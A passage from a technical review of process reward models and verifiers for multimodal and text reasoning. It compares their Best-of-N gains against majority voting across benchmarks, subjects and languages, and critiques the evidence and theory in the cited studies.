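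Cao and Xie also report results on R-Bench-V, a visual reasoning benchmark with a different mix of problems that is further from the tuning data. When one version of DreamPRM-1.5 chose among four solutions, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 27.9 to 31.3. With the other version, it rose to 30.8. These gains are encouraging, but they don't report a voting baseline for comparison.

DreamPRM-1.5 also improved three open models on five other benchmarks. With the version trained on more data, the average gain over a single solution was 4.2 points for an InternVL2.5 model, 3.2 for InternVL3-8B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At least some of the verifier's training solutions came from VisualPRM400K, where InternVL2.5 models generated the solutions. The gains were a little smaller for the other two models, but those models also started about 11 points higher.

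### Solutions that revise themselves

Newer reasoning models often write long solutions and correct their own mistakes along the way, so a low step score may mark an error that the model later fixes. Suppose a model solving the triangle problem states the formula, claims that BC = 10, then writes "no, 10 is the length of AC, so BC = 8", and concludes that the area is 24. An accurate PRM might score these steps 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Another solution reads the figure correctly but forgets to halve the product and answers 48, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The wrong solution scores higher on both the mean (0.73 against 0.70) and the minimum (0.4 against 0.1), even though each step's score is reasonable.

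Scoring only the last step, or the whole solution, would avoid this penalty. The verifier would still have to recognise that a later step replaces an earlier one, and its training data may contain few examples of this. Solutions in VisualPRM400K average only 127 words and 5.6 steps. Adding Monte Carlo labels for a self-correcting model's solutions wouldn't easily fix this, because almost every step would be labelled correct, as in the Athena experiments.

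Of the 2,866 solutions in VisualProcessBench, 825 were written by QvQ-72B-Preview, an early reasoning model for images, and a quarter of all the solutions are longer than 552 words. But Wang and colleagues break down the verifiers' scores by the source of the question, not by the model that wrote the solution, so the results don't show whether verifiers do worse on QvQ's solutions.

The experiments with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini don't settle the matter either. Both models reason at length before they answer, but OpenAI hides that reasoning, so the verifiers received only the solutions the models wrote afterwards, which would have left out most of the false starts.

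None of the Best-of-N tests described here has a multimodal PRM rank long solutions that still contain their revisions, and none uses a policy model released in 2026. The strongest policy model tested, GPT-5-mini, was released in 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026.

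## Does a verifier work on unfamiliar subjects, images and languages?

Selecting solutions with a multimodal PRM usually still beats generating a single solution when the problems are new to the PRM, but so does majority voting. In the tests that report both, the PRM's results range from almost five points above voting to well below it.

### Training without advanced mathematics

Ong and colleagues ran the most deliberate test of domain shift. They left advanced mathematics out of their training data, so the closest material was 25,000 solutions to addition and subtraction problems about simple rendered scenes. They then tested their verifiers on MathVista and on MathVision, a harder mathematics benchmark. The table shows the results when their 7-billion-parameter verifier gave each of 16 solutions a one-shot score. The last column shows the results for VisualPRM, which was trained on advanced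 mathematics and scored solutions in the same way.

| Policy model | MathVista, single solution | With verifier | MathVision, single solution | With verifier | With VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.0 | 64.1 | 21.2 | 21.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8 | 71.0 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 76.9 | 78.3 | 36.7 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 58.9 | 63.3 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
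| Gemma3-27B | 61.6 | 65.2 | 32.4 | 40.9 | 37.2 |

With the 3-billion-parameter verifier included, the gains over a single solution ranged from 0.8 to 4.4 points on MathVista and from 0.6 to 8.5 points on MathVision. MathVision is the stricter test, because some MathVista questions, such as reading the volume of a measuring cup in a photograph, resemble the general picture questions in the training data.

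The comparison with VisualPRM is more informative than the gains, because sampling 16 solutions helps both verifiers. The verifier trained without advanced mathematics outperformed VisualPRM on MathVision for three of the four policy models. This shows that a verifier can work without such training data, but not that the data is useless, because the two verifiers also differ in their base models and labels.

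Error detection transferred too. On VisualProcessBench, where over 90% of the solutions are to questions from mathematics benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter verifier had a macro-F1 of 61.9, compared with 43.4 for its base model and 62.0 for VisualPRM. The 7-billion-parameter verifier improved less over its base model, from 51.0 to 58.6.

### The same results against a majority vote

The largest gains over a single solution were on PuzzleVQA, the set of abstract pattern puzzles, where Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved by almost 21 points. This is weak evidence of transfer, because 199,000 of the 290,000 training solutions are for RAVEN's pattern puzzles.

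Much of the improvement on puzzles also comes from sampling several solutions. Gemma3-27B scored 50.8 on PuzzleVQA with a single solution, about 67.5 with either verifier, and 69.8 with majority voting. The next table shows how far Ong and colleagues' verifiers scored above or below majority voting, with the 3-billion-parameter verifier first and the 7-billion-parameter one second.

| Policy model | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
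|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.5 / +1.8 | +2.4 / +3.9 | +1.1 / +0.9 | −3.2 / −2.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | −0.6 / +0.7 | +2.6 / +4.0 | +4.8 / +4.6 | −1.3 / +1.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | −2.4 / −2.2 | −1.7 / −0.9 | +2.5 / +1.5 | +1.6 / +1.4 |
| Average | 0.0 | +1.7 | +2.5 | −0.3 |

The gains on MMMU, the university-level benchmark, are the best evidence of transfer in the experiment. The training data contains school science but no university subjects, and nearly all of the gain came from the verifier, since voting hardly helped. Ong and colleagues describe the gains as modest and suggest that selection helps less when a question depends on specialist knowledge. With only the full training set, rather than the better of two training sets for each benchmark, the average lead on MMMU is 1.8 points.

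On MathVista, by contrast, the verifiers on average did no better than voting. Ong and colleagues give no voting scores for MathVision, so it is unclear how much of the 8.5-point gain there came from sampling.

VisualPRM is a better test of transfer to puzzles because, according to Ong and colleagues, its training data contains no abstract reasoning problems. When they used its average step scores to choose among solutions, Gemma3-27B scored 14 points higher on PuzzleVQA than with a single solution. They take results like this as a sign of some generalisation. But VisualPRM did worse than voting in 11 of 12 comparisons on the two puzzle benchmarks, and on PuzzleVQA it was almost six points behind on average.

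### From school problems to competition problems

The *MM-PRM* verifier learned only from school mathematics. Its tests on other benchmarks therefore change the difficulty and the style of the figures but not the subject. The baseline is a random pick from the same 16 solutions. Averaged over five policy models with 8 to 78 billion parameters, the verifier gained:

- 9.7 points on held-out school problems like those in training
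- 7.1 points on competition problems from OlympiadBench
- 5.0 points on MathVerse
- 4.9 points on MathVision
- 4.5 points on MathVista

The verifier clearly still works on harder problems. The benchmarks differ in how often the 16 solutions include a right answer, so the drop from 9.7 to about 5 doesn't measure how much worse the verifier is on those problems. The OlympiadBench result is less reliable for strong policy models. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so the gains of 3.1 and 3.7 points for InternVL2.5-38B and InternVL2.5-78B are only about five questions each.

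These benchmarks have no voting scores either. If voting accounts for half to three-quarters of the gain, as it does elsewhere, the verifier itself added about one to two and a half points on the last three benchmarks.

### From images to text

VisualPRM's training problems all come with an image. Wang and colleagues also used it to choose among eight solutions to text-only problems, from MATH-500 (500 hard mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

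| Policy model | MATH-500, single solution | With VisualPRM | GPQA-Diamond, single solution | With VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5 | 81.6 | 36.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.1 | 85.4 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1 | 85.2 | 49.0 | 55.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.8 | 66.2 | 29.3 | 34.3 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 75.4 | 80.0 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 70.4 | 77.8 | 47.5 | 51.0 |

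All 12 scores rose, with average gains of 5.3 points on MATH-500 and 5.4 on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond is the harder test of transfer, since VisualPRM trained on plenty of mathematics but not on graduate science. Gains on GSM8K's grade-school problems were only 0.2 to 2.9 points, because most of the models already solved over 90% of them.

The comparison is again with a single solution, and Wang and colleagues report no majority vote for these benchmarks. Some of the baselines are also doubtful, because a single run on 500 questions can only score in steps of 0.2 points and so can't score 75.5 or 83.1. Those figures must be averages over several runs or come from a different test. The results make it likely that VisualPRM can rank text-only solutions, but they don't show that it ranks them better than a majority vote would.

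### The disagreement over MathVista

Wang and colleagues report that VisualPRM raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista score by 2.5 points, from 67.8 to 70.3. Ong and colleagues ran VisualPRM themselves and write that MathVista scores fell by one to two points. Their detailed results show that this depends on how they used it:

| Policy model | Single solution | VisualPRM, averaged steps | VisualPRM, one-shot | Majority vote |
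|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.8 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 76.9 | 76.7 | 75.4 | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 58.9 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 61.6 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 63.8 |

The drop of 1.5 to 2.1 points occurs with one-shot scoring, where VisualPRM scores a whole solution as a single step. Steps in its training data average 23 words, so a whole solution is unlike the steps it was trained on. Wang and colleagues instead average the scores of individual steps. When Ong and colleagues did the same, the changes ranged from −1.1 to +0.3 points. This narrows the disagreement for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where Ong and colleagues found a gain of 0.3 points and Wang and colleagues found a gain of 2.5.

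Differences in the prompts may explain the rest. Wang and colleagues asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Ong and colleagues told the policy model to list everything relevant in the image before reasoning, and warned that a teacher would grade both parts. The resulting solutions have long steps with headings and bullet points, and they open with a separate description of the image, which VisualPRM's training solutions lack. For MathVision, Ong and colleagues list a plainer prompt that only asks the model to solve the problem step by step. VisualPRM improved all four policy models by 2.8 to 4.8 points on that benchmark, even with one-shot scoring. This fits the explanation, but the problems differ as well as the prompts.

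The difference in the number of sampled solutions is a less likely cause. Ong and colleagues sampled 16 and Wang and colleagues sampled eight, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments, VisualPRM's MathVista scores were higher with 16 than with eight.

The results conflict more when VisualPRM is compared with voting. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, VisualPRM with eight solutions beat voting on MathVista by 2.6 points for InternVL2.5-8B and 6.8 for MiniCPM-V2.6. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, it lost to voting for all three policy models that had a voting score, by 2.0 to 5.1 points when its step scores were averaged. Voting found right answers among the candidates, but VisualPRM often scored other solutions higher. Resolving the conflict would require running VisualPRM on solutions from one policy model under both prompts. Until then, a change of prompt remains a possible source of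 shift, even if the benchmark and the policy model stay the same.

### Questions that depend more on the image

In ViLBench, Tu and colleagues compared MathVerse questions that rely mainly on text with ones that rely mainly on the image, using solutions written by GPT-4o. Seven general multimodal models, none trained as verifiers, scored each step from 1 to 5. Choosing solutions by these scores raised average accuracy from 58.9 to 62.0 on the text-heavy questions but lowered it from 51.0 to 48.9 on the image-heavy ones. Scoring whole solutions gave almost the same results (62.2 and 49.0), so scoring step by step did not cause the difference. They conclude that these models are better at criticising text than at checking it against an image.

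Training can overcome this, at least on geometry. Wang and colleagues found that VisualPRM beat voting among eight solutions on the vision-only version of MathVerse, by 5.3 points for InternVL2.5-8B and 4.3 for MiniCPM-V2.6. But VisualPRM's training data includes six collections of mathematics problems with images, most of them geometry, so it had trained on similar problems.

Tu and colleagues tested whether a verifier trained on mathematics works on general visual questions. They compared URSA's verifier with their own 3-billion-parameter PRM, which was trained on mathematics, everyday photographs and school science. The 600 test questions cover mathematics, university subjects and real-world scenes. Averaged over four policy models and several sample sizes, their PRM scored 31.5, URSA's verifier scored 30.6, and three general models used as verifiers scored 28.9 to 30.2.

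They conclude that URSA's verifier doesn't generalise well beyond mathematics, but the evidence is thin. A difference of 0.9 points is about five questions out of 600, and URSA's verifier still did slightly better than the untrained models. At least 250 of the questions come from mathematics benchmarks, and about 80% of the mixed training data is mathematics too. A separate score for the photographs would have been a better test.

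### Exam questions in eleven languages

*Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) is the only study here that varies the language, and it got its best result from plain self-consistency. It used EXAMS-V, a collection of multiple-choice school exam questions in which the image contains the question, the options and any figure. The main tests cover 4,651 questions in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hungarian and Polish. The subjects range from physics to politics, tourism and Islamic studies.

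Baxevanakis and Yang used the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Ong and colleagues as the verifier. Two policy models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B, each wrote eight solutions per question. If at least five of the eight agreed, the program kept the majority answer. Otherwise the PRM gave each solution a one-shot score, and the program chose the highest-scoring one. Baxevanakis and Yang also tried using the policy model, without special training, as a critic that rated its own solutions for purpose, logic and agreement with the image.

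| Policy model | Majority vote | PRM | Untrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.60 | 66.05 | 65.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.49 | 81.40 | 81.01 |

The PRM's gain of 0.45 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B amounts to about 21 questions and is not statistically significant. For Qwen3.5-4B, the PRM corrected 51 wrong answers and made 55 correct ones wrong. Given the number of changed answers, the margins of error are roughly 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B. At least for this procedure, the results therefore rule out the lead of two to three points that multimodal PRMs typically have on familiar problems.

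Other changes mattered far more. Switching from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the newer, smaller Qwen3.5-4B added 11.4 points with the same settings. Doubling the length limit for each solution added another 3.7, because many solutions had been cut off before they gave an answer. The final system used no verifier and came first in a public competition, with 84.1% on a separate test set.

### Why rescoring didn't help

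Baxevanakis and Yang measured the score gap between the PRM's two highest-scoring solutions whenever the PRM changed an answer. The average gap was 0.049 when the change corrected a wrong answer and 0.048 when it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Ignoring the PRM's choice whenever the gap was small would therefore probably discard good and bad changes at about the same rate.

The untrained critic failed more visibly. It gave 40% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's solutions the same score, 0.75. Its scores averaged 0.713 for correct solutions and 0.687 for wrong ones, and only 40% of the solutions it gave a perfect score were correct.

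The agreement rule also limited how many errors any verifier could correct. Baxevanakis and Yang report that it left 26% of the questions for rescoring, and that voting got about 37% of these right. (They attribute this breakdown to Qwen3.5-4B, but it implies an overall accuracy of 65.7%, which matches Qwen2.5-VL-7B.) Voting got about 760 of these questions wrong, which left plenty for a good verifier to correct. But it also got about 830 wrong where at least five solutions agreed, and the PRM never scored those.

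It is also hard to say how much the PRM's lead over voting shrank on these exams. On the benchmarks that Ong and colleagues chose, the same PRM beat voting by only 1.1 points on average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Here it led by 0.45 points but could rescore only a quarter of the questions, so the decline may be small. Baxevanakis and Yang report accuracy by language for voting but not for the PRM, so the results don't show whether the PRM did worse in Arabic than in English, or whether unfamiliar subjects mattered more than unfamiliar languages.

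### Guided search without the image

Baxevanakis and Yang also used the PRM to guide Qwen3.5-4B, with a version of the shrinking beam that had narrowly beaten Best-of-8 on mostly mathematical benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B first described the image and then reasoned from that description alone, while the PRM scored each step with access to the image. This search scored 80.74%, compared with 81.13% for voting on the same questions, and used 8.7 times as much compute. It corrected 233 wrong answers and made 250 correct ones wrong.

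Baxevanakis and Yang blame the PRM's high scores. The PRM gave description steps an average of 0.962 and reasoning steps 0.849, so good and bad candidates differed little in score. On 71.9% of the questions, every surviving partial solution led to the same answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy model would have produced a lot of agreement without the PRM. Their results imply that at least seven of eight ordinary solutions also agreed on about three-quarters of the questions.

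The search did more harm than good on those easy questions. Where at least seven solutions agreed, voting was right 91.8% of the time, and the search corrected 48 answers but spoiled 119. On all the other questions together, it corrected 185 and spoiled 131. However, 37 of the corrections probably came from questions where none of the eight ordinary solutions had given a readable answer. Baxevanakis and Yang found that those could be remedied with much less compute by making the model output one of the option letters at the end of its reasoning.

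The missing image may have done more harm than the PRM. In a pilot with 200 questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary voting scored 65.5%. Describing the image twice and reasoning from the descriptions scored 55.0% without the PRM and 60.5% with PRM-guided search. This is only weak evidence that the PRM helped, because the guided version used about twice as many model calls and the margin of error is seven points. Still, the study can't separate the effect of the PRM from the effect of hiding the image. A fairer test would let the policy model see the image throughout the search.

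Both policy models are also small and, like the PRM, belong to the Qwen family. Baxevanakis and Yang acknowledge that another family might behave differently. They suggest that a PRM trained on multilingual questions outside mathematics might do better, but they didn't train one.

### Medicine, charts, science and video

Researchers have applied step-level rewards to medical images, charts and videos, but mostly to train policy models. Several of these methods compare a model's reasoning with a reference solution, so they can't score a new question at test time:

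- *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that stays close to a reference explanation of a medical image.
- *Chart-RVR* (2025) does something similar for charts, comparing the data a model reads and the steps it takes with a reference.
- *VideoVera* (2026) uses fixed rules to compare reasoning about a video with annotations such as object locations and the times of actions.

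*ProcessThinker* (2026) scores steps in video reasoning by sampling continuations, as in Monte Carlo labelling. Training with these rewards raised accuracy on a set of mathematics questions about videos by 6.5 points. The method changes the policy model, though, so the result doesn't show whether a PRM could choose among finished answers about a video.

Some PRMs are built for medicine. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of how well PRMs find errors in medical reasoning, describes several, including Med-PRM, which looks up medical sources before it judges a step. Med-PRM's developers report over 80% accuracy on MedQA with 8-billion-parameter models. MedQA is a set of written exam questions, so this result is evidence about text rather than scans or X-rays. A single worked example from Tu and colleagues comes closest to a test on medical images.

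Many of the benchmarks above include charts and school science. But VisualPRM and the verifiers of Ong and colleagues both had charts and science diagrams in their training data, so their results on such questions don't measure transfer. To measure it, researchers would have to leave charts out of the training data and then test on them, as Ong and colleagues did with advanced mathematics.

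## What do text-only studies show about transfer?

Text-only studies of verifiers cover a wider range of subjects than studies with images, and more of them include a majority vote for comparison. In these studies, PRMs trained on mathematics help with physics, chemistry and programming but add almost nothing in history or philosophy.

### From mathematics to law and philosophy

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions per question. Each verifier scored a solution by its lowest step score, and these scores weighted a vote among the solutions. The table shows each verifier's lead over an unweighted majority vote. The paper's own verifier, VersaPRM, is in the last column and was also trained on questions from all 14 categories.

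| Category | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| All 14 categories | 57.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

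The two mathematics PRMs help mainly where solutions involve calculation. Each category has about 150 questions, so Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's lead of 0.4 points in law is about half a question. (The paper's abstract gives this lead as 1.3 points, which is Math-Shepherd's figure.)

Weighted voting also hides the harm a poor verifier can do. With Best-of-N, which depends entirely on the verifier, the mathematics PRMs did not beat voting in any group of subjects outside mathematics.

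To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the correct answers and a definition of a bad step, and had it look for the first bad step in each of 84,098 solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. They checked a small sample by hand and estimate that it labelled about 75% of the solutions correctly. When they withheld both the answers and the definition, its agreement with their own judgements on sound solutions fell from 83% to 7%. *ScalePRM* got better results in mathematics from a judge that did not know the answer, but the drop that Zeng and colleagues saw may be due to the missing definition rather than the missing answers.

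Even with these noisy labels, VersaPRM beat voting in every category. It gained least in history, which had only 81 training questions, compared with about 500 for law. It also slightly outperformed voting on law questions when DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger policy model, generated the solutions.

These results show that broader training data can fix the weakness, but they don't show that a verifier can handle a subject it never trained on. VersaPRM's training questions came from the same benchmark and categories as the test questions, and the same policy model generated both sets of solutions. Zeng and colleagues checked whether the question format alone explained the gain by training one PRM on only the mathematics questions and another on a random mix of the same size. The PRM trained on the mix did better in mathematics and in other subjects, so the range of subjects contributed to the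 gain.

### Four kinds of verifier

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the VersaPRM data to compare step scores with whole-solution verdicts. They trained four verifiers from the same base models: a discriminative PRM, a discriminative ORM, and a generative version of each, which writes out its check before giving a verdict.

In mathematics, the generative verifiers did better than the discriminative PRM, which beat the discriminative ORM. On MMLU-Pro, with solutions from five policy models, the generative ORM did best, the two discriminative verifiers did about as well as each other, and the generative PRM did worst. The pattern was the same with two other base models.

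Lee and colleagues then used the same verifiers on three new benchmarks, which is a better test of transfer. The generative ORM did best on GPQA-Diamond's graduate science questions. On MedQA's medical questions and LEXam's law exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. However, only two policy models were usable on those exams, because the other three did worse than random guessing.

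Label quality could explain a good part of the change in ranking, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that step scores are a bad idea outside mathematics. The mathematics PRMs learned from human labels, while the MMLU-Pro PRMs learned from automatic labels that were wrong for about a quarter of the solutions. The ORMs needed only the known final answers. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in mathematics, the discriminative PRM got much worse.

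The generative PRM tolerated noisy labels better but had fewer training examples than the generative ORM (94,156 compared with 171,780). As with ThinkPRM, each written check in its training data had to match all the step labels, and long solutions seldom passed this filter. The generative PRM improved least over voting in categories where the filter changed the typical solution length most. However, relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash and loosening the filter kept more examples without improving the results, so the filter may not be the main cause.

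### Do step errors compound with length?

Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs become less reliable as solutions get longer. If a verifier passes each valid step with probability 0.98, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass every step of a correct 10-step solution about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but every step of a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time. To reach 82% on the 50-step solution, it would have to pass 99.6% of valid steps.

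This matters most when the candidates differ in length, because false alarms affect equally long solutions about equally. Suppose a wrong 10-step solution contains one error, which the verifier misses half the time. The verifier then passes the whole solution with probability 0.5 × 0.98⁹, or 42%, which is more often than it passes the correct 50-step one.

The paper's formal argument assumes that a solution's score is the product of its step scores. The logarithm of the score is then a sum, so errors in the step scores add up. For a solution with T steps, the expected squared error of a discriminative PRM's log score is at least

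(σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the minimum average variance of the per-step error. Only errors at most k steps apart can be correlated, and ρ limits how strongly they can offset each other. If the bracketed term is positive, the error grows at least in proportion to T. For an ORM, Lee and colleagues derive a bound that doesn't depend on T.

The argument about ORMs is weak because it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't grow with solution length, which is nearly what it is trying to prove. ORMs could also be less accurate on long solutions. The proof also multiplies the step scores, whereas the experiments use the lowest step score for the discriminative PRM and a final yes-or-no verdict for the generative one. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between using the minimum, mean, product and last step. If errors compounding across steps were the main problem, using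 only the last step should have helped more.

Their measurements are better evidence. They grouped solutions by length, from 1–2 steps up to 14–162, and found that both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs as length increased. The pattern across subjects is less clear. The generative PRM's lead over voting was smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the discriminative PRM's lead was almost unrelated to length (−0.06). With only 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 in either direction could easily be chance.

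Longer solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake and correct it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and the PRMs did particularly badly on these. Larger PRMs did worse on them than smaller ones, while larger ORMs did better. Lee and colleagues treat these solutions as recoveries, but some may have reached the right answer by luck, and a PRM is right to reject those. The formal proof doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that a correct final step means every earlier step was correct.

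To test whether the ORMs did well here just by recognising right answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, so they do depend on the reasoning.

### Generative verifiers on physics and code

Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM, a generative PRM, transferred better than a discriminative PRM built from the same base model. They trained both models only on mathematics, using about 8,000 step labels for ThinkPRM and about 712,000 for the discriminative PRM. ThinkPRM scored 8 points higher on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and 4.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

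The tests had only 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. The 8-point physics gap occurred with 32 solutions per question, where the discriminative PRM's accuracy had dropped sharply. Both leads are over another verifier, so ThinkPRM's lead over a majority vote could be smaller.

Lee and colleagues' results on medicine and law support the claim that written checks help, but not the claim that each step must be judged separately. When they trained each verifier only on the MMLU-Pro category it was tested on, rather than on all 14, the discriminative verifiers lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative ones lost little or improved. This is probably because writing a check makes better use of what the base model already knows. But the generative ORM took over 100 times as long per solution as the discriminative verifiers.

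*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generative verifier on mathematics. The verifier checks a solution forwards, then backwards from the conclusion, and can run Python code. It gives a verdict on the whole solution, so it is an ORM. Compared with its untrained base model, it raised the score on LiveCodeBench from 57.1 to 70.9 and on HotpotQA from 40.0 to 66.0. The HotpotQA gain is more surprising because its questions require combining facts from several documents. The comparison includes other models as verifiers but not majority voting.

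### From mathematics to code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, are more optimistic about discriminative PRMs. They trained two PRMs from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics and one on programming, and used them to choose among solutions to programming problems. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Policy model | N | Single solution | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
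|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4 | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM beat voting in 11 of the 12 individual comparisons. It also beat the code PRM in eight, tied in two and lost in two. Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise well from mathematics to code.

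The mathematics PRM probably judged code better than the code PRM did because the code PRM had worse labels. A language model labelled the code PRM's training steps, while the mathematics data combined human labels from PRM800K with automatic ones from Math-Shepherd and kept only steps on which several models agreed. The mathematics PRM's lead over voting is therefore better evidence of transfer than its lead over the code PRM. However, the lead over voting may still overstate transfer, because two correct programs are rarely identical, which makes voting less effective for code than for questions with a short answer.

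Chen and colleagues also compared how a language model processes the mathematics and code solutions that the mathematics PRM chose. The chosen solutions were more alike than unselected ones (30.95 against 26.75 on their similarity measure), and solutions that reconsider earlier steps tended to score higher. The researchers infer from this that the PRM recognises reasoning patterns common to both fields. But a preference for a certain style would produce the same result, and style is a less dependable guide to correctness.

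### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because some test subjects that are closer to mathematics than others. A verifier can often judge a physics solution or a program by following the calculation line by line. A law question may depend on one rule, and a verifier that doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the solution states it correctly. But the name of a subject is only a rough guide to how well a verifier will transfer to it. In the VersaPRM experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained 1.7 points in business but only 0.3 in computer science.

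The studies also used different base models. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two PRMs on the multi-domain data, one built from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B and the other from the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both had already been trained on PRM800K. The Llama version did better, which they attribute to the specialist's limited general knowledge. The code study used a general-purpose model about nine times the size of VersaPRM's base model. The resulting PRM's success on code may owe as much to that model's existing knowledge of programming as to the mathematics training. Testing the same 72-billion-parameter PRM on law and history would help settle this.

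### Does theory explain the transfer?

*VeriBound* tries to explain even more distant transfer, from formal logic to ordinary language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* reports that PRMs trained on software-checked steps from logic and theorem proving also got better at finding mistakes in informal reasoning. A similar experiment in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) showed a weaker effect. Training on 20,000 synthetic symbolic examples raised a model's F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, well below the 67.5 that *ScalePRM* reached by training on mathematics.

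Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, derive an upper limit on a PRM's error rate on new tasks. In simplified form, it is

error on new tasks ≤ training error + label error + D + 2DL + complexity terms

D measures how different the new steps are from the training steps, from 0 if the two sets have the same distribution to 1 if one could always tell which set a step came from. L measures how sharply the PRM's output can change between similar steps. The complexity terms shrink with more training data and grow with how far training moves the model from its starting point.

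The limit is of little use when the tasks differ a lot. Logical formulas and English sentences are easy to tell apart, so D should be close to 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Even with D = 0.3, L = 1 and a training error of 5%, the limit is 95% before adding the label error and complexity terms. The theorem also assumes that steps with similar internal representations have similar labels. In the triangle problem, "BC = 8" and "BC = 10" differ by one number, but only one is correct.

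The paper reports much tighter limits, but they don't match its formula. It lists a limit of 0.252 for D = 0.30, but the formula adds D to terms that can't be negative, so the limit can't be below 0.30. The error rates are also inconsistent. One table lists an error of 8.2% beside an accuracy of 78.6%.

A second theorem limits how often Best-of-N picks a wrong answer. If a single solution is right with probability p, and the PRM misjudges a share ε of steps, the limit is

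(1 − p)ᴺ + N × ε × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ + [N(N − 1) ÷ 2] × ε²

An accuracy of 78.6% means that ε is 0.214. With N = 5 and p = 0.5, the formula guarantees an error rate of at most 56%, but a random pick would be wrong only 50% of the time. With N = 8, the last term alone is 1.28, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the formula guarantees nothing. The formula also leaves out the number of steps in a solution, which is central to the compounding argument.

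Rahman and Alsharari infer that the best N is about 1/ε, or five in this case. By that rule, a PRM would need a step error below 0.8% to keep improving up to 128 solutions, as VisualPRM did. No verifier in this report comes close to that on human-labelled steps. The theory is right that label errors and unfamiliar tasks are risks, but it can't be used to predict how well a particular PRM will transfer.

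### What should carry over to images

The benefit of broad training data should carry over to multimodal verifiers, because checking reasoning about law or biology requires knowledge of the subject whether the question is text or a picture. A multimodal verifier probably needs even more varied data, since it also has to handle different kinds of image.

Some multimodal evidence supports the results for whole-solution verdicts, because the PRMs that Ong and colleagues trained worked better with one-shot scoring than with averaged step scores. VisualPRM beat its outcome-trained version, but mostly on mathematics benchmarks, where Lee and colleagues also found that discriminative PRMs did better. Future studies could test whether VisualPRM's advantage disappears on documents and photographs.

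Compounding errors should matter less for the multimodal verifiers tested so far. Solutions in VisualPRM400K average 5.6 steps. If mistakes were independent, a verifier that passes 98% of valid steps would pass every step of a valid solution that long about 89% of the time. Mistakes are less likely to be independent when there is a figure, because one misread detail can affect the verdict on every step that uses it, so a longer solution adds fewer new mistakes than this calculation suggests.

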